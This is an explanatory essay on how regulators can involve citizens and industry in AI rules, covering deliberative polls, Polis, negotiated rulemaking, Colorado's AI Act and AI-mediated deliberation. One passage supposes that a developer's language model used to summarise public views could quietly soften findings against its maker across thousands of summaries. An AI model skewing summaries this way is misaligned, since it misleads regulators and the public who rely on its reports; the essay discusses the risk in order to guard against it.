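Support for strict rules fell slightly but stayed very high. Support for disclosing algorithms, which companies often resist, fell by a third. An ordinary survey would have shown the ministry that five people in six wanted disclosure, but not how easily many of them would change their minds. The software also transcribed the discussions, so officials could look for the arguments that persuaded people.

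The poll did less to settle its opening question of whether to rely on platforms' self-regulation or on the government. At least 71% of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should. A regulator that wants to know which one people prefer has to ask them to pick between the two.

The participants were also much better educated than Taiwan as a whole. Nearly nine in ten had at least a college degree, and digital professionals filled 12 of the 44 groups. The published results compare participants only with their own earlier answers. Some other polls add a control group, which answers the same surveys without deliberating, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the month's news. For example, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,545 people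 who had discussed chatbots with 1,108 who had not.

The Taiwanese ministry took the results to a meeting with international technology companies that April. It also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law, which would require platforms to block fraudulent advertisements and label deepfakes. The law passed, but the government had drafted it around the time of the poll, so it is hard to say how much the citizens influenced it. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), an entry in a database of public participation, classes the exercise as "involve", one level above ordinary consultation.

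Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says that more than 85% of participants backed a package that included making platforms liable for victims' full losses and slowing down traffic to platforms that refused to comply. The ministry's list of results shows about that level of support for fines and suspensions, but doesn't include either of those two measures. Tang also says that impersonation advertisements fell by more than 94% in a year and concludes that "the problem is solved." That conclusion goes too far, because TikTok alone removed 45,063 scam advertisements between late 2025 and early 2026, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026).

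### Mapping opinions with Polis

Taiwan has also used Polis, a program that lets thousands of people take part without meeting. Participants read short statements, many of them written by other participants, and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. Here are five invented voters:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chi | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
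| Developers should pay for works they train on | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Anything on the open web should be free to train on | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Developers should list their training sources | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| AI-generated voices should carry a label | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The program turns each person's votes into numbers, such as 1 for agree and −1 for disagree, and places people who vote alike close together on a map. Ana, Ben and Chi voted identically, so they form one cluster. Dan and Eve differ on one statement but are closer to each other than to anyone else, so they form another.

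To find common ground, Polis takes the share of each cluster that agrees with a statement, adjusts for small numbers of votes, and multiplies the shares together, so a large cluster cannot outvote a small one. Without the adjustment, labelling scores 100% × 100% = 100%, listing sources scores 100% × 50% = 50%, and payment scores 100% × 0% = 0%. A simple count would give payment a 60% majority because the first cluster is larger.

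For *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill recruited more than 1,000 Americans to use a new version of Polis. The participants cast 87,317 votes and formed two clusters. The larger, with 773 people, wanted many kinds of AI regulation, while the smaller, with 273, was more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach. Both clusters wanted social media to mark AI-made posts and agreed that "AI must be regulated to prevent misuse, protect privacy, and ensure ethical development".

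The main objection to looking for common ground is that it can produce sentences like that one, which a developer's lobbyist and a campaigner could both happily sign. In the table, the most popular statement is about labels, while payment, the subject of the real dispute, is at the bottom. A minister who read only the list of shared statements might think the dispute was nearly over.

A regulator can also use the voting data to identify the statements that divide the clusters most sharply, and publish them beside the list of statements both clusters support. It can also ask more specific questions. If both clusters support "accountability", for example, officials could test statements on who should pay when nobody can find the cause of an accident.

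Discussion can also expose the conflict. *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes meetings held in 2023 after an online exercise. One concern was whether workers or employers would benefit from the labour that AI saves. Participants could agree that the question was important and still want opposite answers.

Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* describes how Taiwan combines Polis data with meetings of professionals and the public on generative AI. That is a sensible division of labour, because Polis can collect a wide range of views cheaply but does not give voters any evidence. It is also easier to manipulate than a mini-public, because an organised group can send its members to vote if participation is open. The people running it also choose the opening statements and remove others, and moderators in the American exercise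 removed 300.

### Writing the rule together

Negotiated rulemaking asks the organised parties to write the rule themselves, unlike a mini-public, whose members don't have to bear the compliance costs of what they recommend. Under the US Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency forms a committee of regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to reach consensus, which means unanimity unless all the members agree to accept less. The agency typically adopts the agreed text as its proposed rule and then runs the usual notice and comment.

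Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, because potential opponents would already have agreed. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) covered all federal agencies over 13 years and found that negotiated rulemaking had not proved better than the ordinary procedure on either measure. Opponents challenged 6 of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for its rules overall. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who got a seat or whether the final rule matches the agreement.

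Twelve rules are too few to establish that negotiation causes lawsuits, especially as agencies may choose unusually contentious subjects for it. But half of the twelve ended up in court, which would be unlikely if negotiation prevented most lawsuits. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted the method since the early 1980s, disputed how Coglianese measured both time and litigation. A simple count of lawsuits gives a minor challenge the same weight as an attack on the whole rule. Coglianese himself cautions that a lawsuit does not prove that the process failed.

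A different reply is that speed and lawsuits were the wrong tests. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, by Freeman and Langbein, uses a study of Environmental Protection Agency rules to argue that negotiation produces better information, more learning and more trust. It also argues that negotiation made rules more legitimate, which it defines as more acceptable to the people involved in developing them. These are real benefits, but the definition leaves out everyone who was not involved. For example, a developer and an employers' association could agree on a rule for recruitment software that both found highly acceptable because no job applicant was there to object.

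### Colorado's third attempt

Colorado recently tried something similar for AI. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Technology companies objected that it would drive developers out of the state. A task force failed to agree on changes. Legislators tried again at a six-day special session in August 2025, which 150 lobbyists attended, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

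That attempt failed over joint and several liability. Suppose a recruitment system unlawfully rejects an applicant, her loss is $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the employer 30%. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from either company. Under a rule based on relative fault, each company owes only its own share, so she gets $30,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* reports that the technology companies would not accept the deal offered. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* blames industry pressure for the failure. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026.

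In October 2025 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, convened a working group on AI policy with members from businesses, technology companies, schools, hospitals, unions, and consumer and civil rights groups. Unlike a committee under the federal Act, it met in private. In March 2026 it unanimously agreed on a framework, which TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes in detail.

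Liability would be divided according to each party's relative fault, individuals would get no new right to sue, and companies would have 90 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. People who lost a job or loan in a decision involving AI would get an explanation within 30 days, a way to correct wrong data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The president of the state's Chamber of Commerce was particularly pleased with the terms on liability and lawsuits.

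The group reached agreement by dropping joint and several liability, which the companies still did not accept. Both sides also had reasons to settle before June. Companies would otherwise have faced the 2024 law, and consumer groups risked losing more of it, since the White House opposed it and the legislature had already delayed it. The changed terms and the deadline therefore probably did more than persuasion to produce the agreement.

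The legislature mostly kept the deal. The law the governor signed on 14 May 2026 omits the earlier duty of reasonable care and the mandatory impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). But legislators cut the period for correcting violations to 60 days. They also invalidated contract terms that shift liability between developers and the firms using their systems, which the framework would have left in place. That should help a small employer whose supplier would otherwise make it accept all the risk.

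The agreement did not bind anyone who had not taken part in negotiating it. The US Federal Trade Commission objected that Colorado had not narrowed the law enough, as the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) indicates. The state's attorney general had to write detailed rules on what companies must tell people, and opened an ordinary consultation on them in August.

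Citizens also discussed the 2024 law in October 2025, the month the governor convened his group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes this deliberative poll, which had control groups and covered the responsibilities of developers and of the firms that use their systems. But only 52 participants lived in Colorado, so a percentage for the state would have a margin of error of about 14 points. A larger Colorado sample could have shown negotiators which concessions informed residents would mind most.

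### Can a language model mediate?

Good mediators are expensive and can handle only a few people at a time. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first large test of a substitute, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. The system works in four steps:

1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question.
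2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would like each draft, and the system picks the draft with the best predicted ranking overall.
4. Members criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators. The revised statements also took account of dissenting views instead of simply following the majority. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)* likewise notes that minority views remained in the final versions.

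This is impressive, though 56% is a modest lead, and people may prefer a statement because it is better written. Accepting it may also commit them to very little. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper by Tessler and colleagues, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A developer and a novelist could both accept that "creators deserve respect" and then resume their argument about payment. But the paper argues that a mediator can also set out exactly where people differ, which would help with a later vote or negotiation. This may be more useful to a regulator than a statement of common ground.

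*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two objections to making consensus the goal. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the training data and the method of combining views contain choices about what deliberation is for. Picking the draft with the best overall ranking is one such choice, since another counting rule might pick a different draft.

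Later experiments have tested AI in other roles. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants used an AI guide to think through an issue before they discussed it. In those groups, discussion reduced the distance between the most extreme opinions by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the two comparison conditions. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which suggests the AI did not push people towards one side.

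Even with a fast mediator, participants still have to read and write a good deal. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the remaining bottleneck and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. The results of *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) are a reason for caution. Researchers gave language models the survey records of people who had taken part in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, then had the models debate in 83 groups of six. Among the real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0% to 59.2%, and the government went ahead. In the two simulated panels, support fell from 47.0% to 44.2% and from 69.5% to 45.0%, so both would have recommended against finishing the reactors.

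### When the mediator's maker is a party to the dispute

Almost any rule on AI liability or training data would affect Google. If a regulator used a Google model to summarise what people think of such a rule, Google would have a conflict of interest even if nobody there interfered. If the model slightly softened "developers must pay" to "developers should act responsibly", the change could go unnoticed across thousands of summaries. Buying the model from a bank or a retailer wouldn't help, because companies that use AI have interests of their own.

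A regulator can reduce the risk by running models from competing developers and an openly available one on the same material, and by asking participants whether the summary reflects what they said. It should also test the system on statements that would cost the model's developer money, because a system that is fair on a topic like school uniforms may still be biased on liability. Competing developers may still share an interest in weak rules, so the regulator also needs to publish the instructions given to the models and check the results by hand, as it would with software that sorts submissions.

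The conflict can begin before deliberation starts, with the choice of question. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, examines projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated on AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies. The organisers had academics and civil society groups vet the briefing material for balance, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it if users had to approve the final action.

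That is useful to companies designing products. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists as its guiding questions how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers who should pay when an agent loses a customer's money. A regulator can learn from such a forum, but it needs to commission its own on liability.

### Choosing a method

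| | Mini-public | Polis | Negotiated rulemaking | AI mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Good on the traits organisers match | Depends on who joins | Organised groups only | Depends on who joins |
| Expertise | Specialists brief citizens | Whatever voters already know | High, from the parties themselves | The model adds no checked evidence |
| Cost | High for each participant | Low | High in staff time | Low once the system exists |
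| Easiest way to manipulate it | Slanted questions or briefings | Organised voting | Choosing the members | Changing the model or its instructions |
| Effect on decisions | Usually advisory | Usually advisory | The agency typically proposes the agreed text | Little record so far |

Most of these methods are weakest on the last row. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) observes that most deliberative experiments have stayed small and have rarely made institutions more responsive. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. Cheaper mediation doesn't help if no one in the ministry has to read the result. Negotiated rulemaking has more effect because its members, unlike randomly chosen citizens, can obstruct a rule they dislike.

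A regulator can partly correct this imbalance by holding the mini-public before negotiations begin and promising to respond publicly to its recommendations before then too. If informed citizens still strongly supported compensation after hearing what it would cost, a developer could no longer count on the proposal being dropped, and might do better to bargain over insurance or a cap on damages than to keep opposing the rule outright.

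## What can a regulator do when the disagreement remains?

A regulator still has to decide disputes that surveys and negotiation don't resolve. It can first identify exactly what the two sides disagree about, to see which parts evidence can settle and which require a choice.

Suppose a national transport safety agency proposes that when a delivery robot injures someone, the company operating it must give that person the robot's logs for the preceding ten minutes. The country has 10,000 such robots, run by 40 companies, and they injure about 120 people a year. At present, a company can refuse to hand over the logs and delete them after a week. Companies oppose the rule because of trade secrets and cost. Injured people say they can't prove their claims without the logs.

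### Sorting the dispute

| Claim | What kind of dispute it is | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors could learn from the logs how our robots navigate | Fact | A test on real logs |
| People lose good claims because they have no logs | Fact | A review of past claims |
| Nobody should bear a loss that only the company can explain | Value | A political decision |
| Small operators would pay far more per robot | Distribution of costs | An exemption, a subsidy or shared equipment |
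| The logs contain video of passers-by | Legal limit | Analysis of data protection law |

Submissions usually mix predictions with value judgments. A company that writes "disclosure would destroy our trade secrets" is predicting what a competitor could learn from its logs and assuming that secrecy matters more than the injured person's claim. An official can separate the two by asking whether the company would still object if the logs contained no secrets. If it would, checking the logs for secrets won't end the dispute, and the company may be more worried about having to pay more claims.

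The agency could test the prediction. Independent engineers would receive ten real logs under a confidentiality agreement and try to work out how the robots navigate. If they learned no more than they could by following a robot down the street, the objection would fail. Both sides should agree on the method beforehand, much as a drug company names its primary endpoint before a trial. Otherwise each side may just cite its own research. Tran and colleagues mention a study of US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, in which only 5% of the scientific papers cited were cited by both sides.

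An agency can't run such a test unless companies give it the logs. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that the British government's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers don't have to tell the institute about incidents, and nothing guarantees action when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.

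No test can show who should bear a loss that nobody can explain. The same committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". An agency can apply the legislature's answer if there is one. If there isn't, the agency should admit that it is making a value judgement instead of presenting its choice as a technical finding.

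People can also support the same rule without sharing values. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and proposes it for people who worry about different risks from AI. Insurers might want the logs so that they can recover money from a robot's manufacturer, while campaigners think people have a right to know what hit them. The agreement would last only as long as the rule served both purposes. If the companies offered the logs to insurers alone, the campaigners would lose the insurers' support.

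### Who pays for the logs?

Arguments about cost are usually about both how large the cost is and who should bear it. Digital Watch's *OECD calls for smarter regulation to boost competitiveness and innovation* describes a survey in which business organisations in 90% of participating countries considered regulation and bureaucracy excessive. The burdens often came from reporting and record-keeping, which the log rule would require. But such widespread complaints about regulation in general are weak evidence about any particular rule, so the agency needs invoices showing what this record-keeping costs.

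Suppose the invoices show that storing the logs costs €10 per robot a year, and that each company needs software costing €15,000 a year to extract them. The whole industry would pay €700,000 a year. The software would cost a company with 3,000 robots €5 per robot a year, but a company with 20 robots would pay €750 per robot.

The agency could exempt small companies, but anyone hit by one of their robots would still have no proof. It might do better to commission the software once and give it to everyone. If that cost €60,000 a year, the total would fall to €160,000, and small companies would have much less to object to.

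The agency also has to decide which company the duty falls on, since the logs may be on the developer's servers rather than the operator's. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of the UK Parliament, found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful than the developers and less able to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. By the same reasoning, the developer should have to hand over any logs that only it holds.

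### Six possible decisions

Once the agency has answered what it can, it has roughly six options. Each of them leaves somebody paying in the meantime.

| Decision | In the example | Who carries the cost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt with reasons | Every company discloses its logs | Companies, and customers if prices rise |
| Narrow the rule | Disclosure only after serious injuries | People with minor injuries |
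| Stage it, with a fixed review | Large fleets now, small fleets after two years | People hit by robots from small fleets |
| Run a trial | Disclosure after half of all accidents | Injured people in the other half |
| Return it to the legislature | The agency asks parliament to decide | Injured people, until parliament acts |
| Wait | Companies may still refuse | Injured people |

Adopting the rule is the only option that gives every injured person the logs straight away. It is also the most expensive option if the agency has misjudged the facts, because companies will already have rebuilt their systems to comply. The other options divide the burden differently, so an official who calls one of them "cautious" should say whom it protects.

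Narrowing a rule works best when the objection concerns only part of it. If the engineers found that a few settings in the logs were secret, the agency could let companies remove those settings and disclose the rest. Limiting disclosure to serious injuries would not protect trade secrets, because a log contains the same information whether the robot bruised someone's leg or broke it.

When the agency stages a rule, it should set the review date, the data that companies must collect and, above all, what happens if nobody acts. A promise of a later review is not enough. The EU's staged option on liability promised a review of strict liability, but the review disappeared along with the bill that contained it. If the rule automatically extends to small fleets after two years, the companies have to argue for stopping the extension, whereas if the rule expires, injured people have to win the argument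 again.

A trial can supply missing evidence, but small numbers limit what it can show. Suppose the agency chose 60 of a year's 120 injured people at random to receive logs, and 50% of them won compensation, compared with 30% of the others. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. Running the trial for two or three years would narrow that range. To be fair to the comparison group, companies should have to preserve everyone's logs and release them when the trial ends, before the time limit for suing runs out.

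The British government told the House of Lords that a bill would create "cross-economy sandboxing powers" so that businesses could test new products in a controlled environment (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). Regulators could use the same approach to test new protections for the public.

### Sending it back to the legislature

In principle, an agency should return the question to the legislature if its statute doesn't let it create rights for injured people, or if the dispute is mainly about who should bear the loss. But this can take years. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models and had still not introduced a dedicated bill more than two years later.

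The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for such a bill on 14 September 2026, after a year-long inquiry. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee asks for a single independent AI regulator with legal powers, and for organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights, and their duties would depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee also wants some uses of AI banned, with a public consultation on the details. One submission to the inquiry, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, also recommended reversing the burden of proof to help victims of algorithmic discrimination.

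Rijo reports that the committee preferred to put broad principles in the statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster. In the robot case, parliament would decide that injured people must receive records they can use, and a code would specify the file format. This division is good as long as the code covers only technical matters. If a code contains the decisions that matter to companies, they will lobby over it just as hard as over a statute, as the EU's code for general-purpose AI showed.

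### When waiting makes sense

The agency may have good reasons to wait. If robots have been on the streets for six months and have injured four people, the agency can't tell which information in the logs would help. A rule that specified today's logs could also be useless after the next software update, and the companies would not recover what they spent complying.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers in a rush rely on the dominant companies' experts, which can lead to regulatory capture. This is a real risk, but waiting reduces it only if the government uses the time to hire its own experts. Otherwise the government will depend on the same companies in two years, when they may be larger.

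Waiting also favours whoever gains from the present law. Suppose a review of past claims suggested that 30 people a year lose good claims worth €20,000 each because they lack proof. Over two years, 60 people would bear €1.2 million in losses that the companies should have paid. The companies would also save the €320,000 that compliance would cost even with the shared software. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because compensation moves a loss from one party to another while compliance uses up money. But the agency can use them to see what it is asking each side to accept.

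Some of the harm from waiting is permanent, because nobody can recover a log that a company deletes before the rule is introduced. A sensible interim measure would require companies to keep the logs of every accident but not yet hand them over. That would cost little and preserve the evidence for the later decision. The British government took no comparable step when it postponed its decision on copyright, and developers still don't have to disclose what they train on.

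An agency that waits should also publish what evidence it lacks, who will collect it and when the agency will decide. Without a deadline, the side that benefits from the delay has little reason to help collect the evidence.

### Keeping influence in the open

Whichever option it chooses, the agency will spend months talking to companies that know more about the robots than it does. Most of the usual safeguards have little direct evidence to support them, so cost matters when choosing among them.

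A regulator can easily publish a record of each meeting with a company. The company could still make a persuasive argument in private, but injured people's lawyers would have a chance to answer it. The record should state what the company asked for, since a list of dates and names would reveal very little.

Funding disclosures should cover the research people cite as well as the people themselves. Hemmerich and colleagues, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and on research that had not been peer reviewed. A study with a conflict of interest can still be right, but an official who knows who funded it will check it more carefully.

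Independent technical staff would probably help most because they could read the logs themselves, but they are expensive. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and that those who gave evidence in February 2026 called for more funding and closer cooperation. The single regulator that the human rights committee recommends could concentrate scarce engineers in one place, but it would also give the largest developers a single body to influence.

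Many governments also limit how soon officials can work for companies they regulated. These limits remove a temptation to favor future employers, but an engineer may refuse a public job that would keep her out of her industry for years. A one-year ban covering only the companies whose cases she handled would deter fewer good candidates.

Close contact between regulators and companies has advantages too. Reiss (2012) argues that companies can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that researchers, instead of "name calling", should find out when a close relationship serves the public. That is the right question, but a regulator should start keeping minutes of its meetings with companies before researchers have fully answered it.

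Finally, injured people need someone to follow the process for them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for governments, foundations and responsible companies to give civil society organisations sustained, independent funding. Company money creates the same problem as it does for patient groups, whose views tend to match their donors' interests. A compulsory levy on all 40 operators, distributed by an independent body, would at least stop any one company from withdrawing its support from a critic.

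### A third party in enforcement

The lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite wanted to go further and give public interest groups legal powers. They call their proposal tripartism, because the group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. In *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), they give the group three rights:

1. It can see all the information the regulator has.
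2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company make a deal.
3. It can sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector, question the findings, receive the report and bring a case if the inspector wrongly failed to act. Most Australian states had recently adopted similar reforms.

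The argument for tripartism starts from a game devised by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company has to cut sulphur pollution. The agency can either be flexible about how the company does it or strictly enforce every rule.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | Pays $2 million, 100 tons removed | Pays $4 million, 125 tons removed |
| Company evades | Pays $1 million, 50 tons removed | Pays $3 million, 75 tons removed |

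The company saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If they deal with each other only once, the company ends up spending $3 million and the agency removes 75 tons, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons. Over many years they can reach the better result if the agency starts out flexible and becomes strict whenever the company evades.

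This breaks down if the agency won't punish. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a number, α, which runs from 0 for an agency that cares only about the public to 1 for an agency that cares only about the company. Suppose each ton removed is worth $40,000 to the public, so 25 tons are worth $1 million. When the company evades, a strict response gains the public $1 million and costs the company $2 million. The agency's own gain, in millions, is therefore:

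(1 − α) × 1 − α × 2 = 1 − 3α

When α exceeds one third, the agency does better in that round by not punishing the company. A group with the right to sue can then punish the company directly or embarrass the agency into punishing it.

The same formula implies that an agency with some sympathy for the company is less tempted to demand expensive equipment after the company has already cut pollution more cheaply. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore consider some capture desirable, and want the third party to prevent only harmful capture.

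In the robot example, an organisation for injured pedestrians could see which parts of a log the agency had let a company remove, attend the meeting about it, and sue the company if it withheld the rest. The organisation would need to sign a confidentiality agreement, because otherwise its right to information would lead to the leak of trade secrets that companies fear.

The proposal is about enforcing existing rules. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. In an earlier article, *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991), they call their case "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out where it holds.

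American banking offers a partial example. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, describes how the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 set broad standards for whether banks met local credit needs. The regulator published lending data, which community groups used to check the banks. This shows that ordinary people can help monitor companies if they have the data, but not that they do it better than a well-funded agency would.

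### Who watches the advocates?

Advocates can be captured too. A company might fund the pedestrians' organisation or offer its director a job. The organisation might also care more about headlines than about helping people with small claims. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that the two underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so their reforms are unlikely to serve the general welfare.

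They had anticipated part of this problem. They suggest making the advocates replaceable, because another body appointed to watch them would itself need watching. If every group can see the deals, a rival can accuse the current representative of becoming too lenient and campaign for its place. Even a group that stays outside can have some effect. In the early 1980s, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. It sometimes declined a place but asked for drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still step in.

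Replaceability works less well if only one organisation speaks for the affected people, as is likely for those injured by delivery robots. It also doesn't make any organisation representative. *Tripartism* mentions a proposal to give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group, and to fund groups according to the vouchers they receive. That would be more democratic than letting officials choose, but well-known charities would probably collect most of the vouchers, and people who don't realise that AI affects them would have no reason to support a group that works on it.

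Ayres and Braithwaite allow the third party to have a stake in the outcome. They suggest that car rental firms, which know cars well and lose money on bad ones, could police the quality of cars. Insurers could play a similar role with the robots. They would push hard for complete logs, but would have little reason to help a pedestrian who had no insurance. The agency should therefore treat any advocate as a source of arguments and evidence, not as a representative of the public.

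### What to publish

Only 33% of the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, give direct feedback to the people they consult, according to its report *Simpler more streamlined and smarter regulations are required* (2025).

A useful response takes each disputed issue separately. It gives the positions by group, says which evidence the regulator accepted or rejected, explains how much weight it gave each consideration, and states what would reopen the decision. Here is how the transport agency might fill in the row on trade secrets, with invented results:

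| Positions by group | Evidence accepted | Evidence rejected | Weight given, and why | Decision | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: 38 of 50 against. Injured people's groups: 10 of 10 for. Insurers: 5 of 6 for. Individuals: 380 of 400 for, 300 of them by template letter | Engineers recovered secret navigation settings from 2 of 10 logs | Companies' forecast of €40 million in lost sales, because they supplied no calculation | Most weight to proof for injured people, because only the company holds it. Some weight to secrecy, but only for the settings | Companies disclose the logs without the settings, which a court-appointed expert may see | A proven leak to a competitor, or more than 1 in 10 accidents that nobody can explain without the settings |

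Companies can see from this row that their objection changed the rule, and why it didn't defeat the rule. They can also challenge the engineers' test or supply the missing calculation. Injured people can see that the agency made a value judgement in their favour, which they may have to defend if the government changes.

The last column is the easiest to leave out, because it commits the agency to admitting a mistake. It should list events that somebody can check, with a number or a date where possible. If the agency wrote only that it would "keep the matter under review", the companies would ask for a review after the first expensive claim, and the pedestrians would ask for one after the first unexplained accident.
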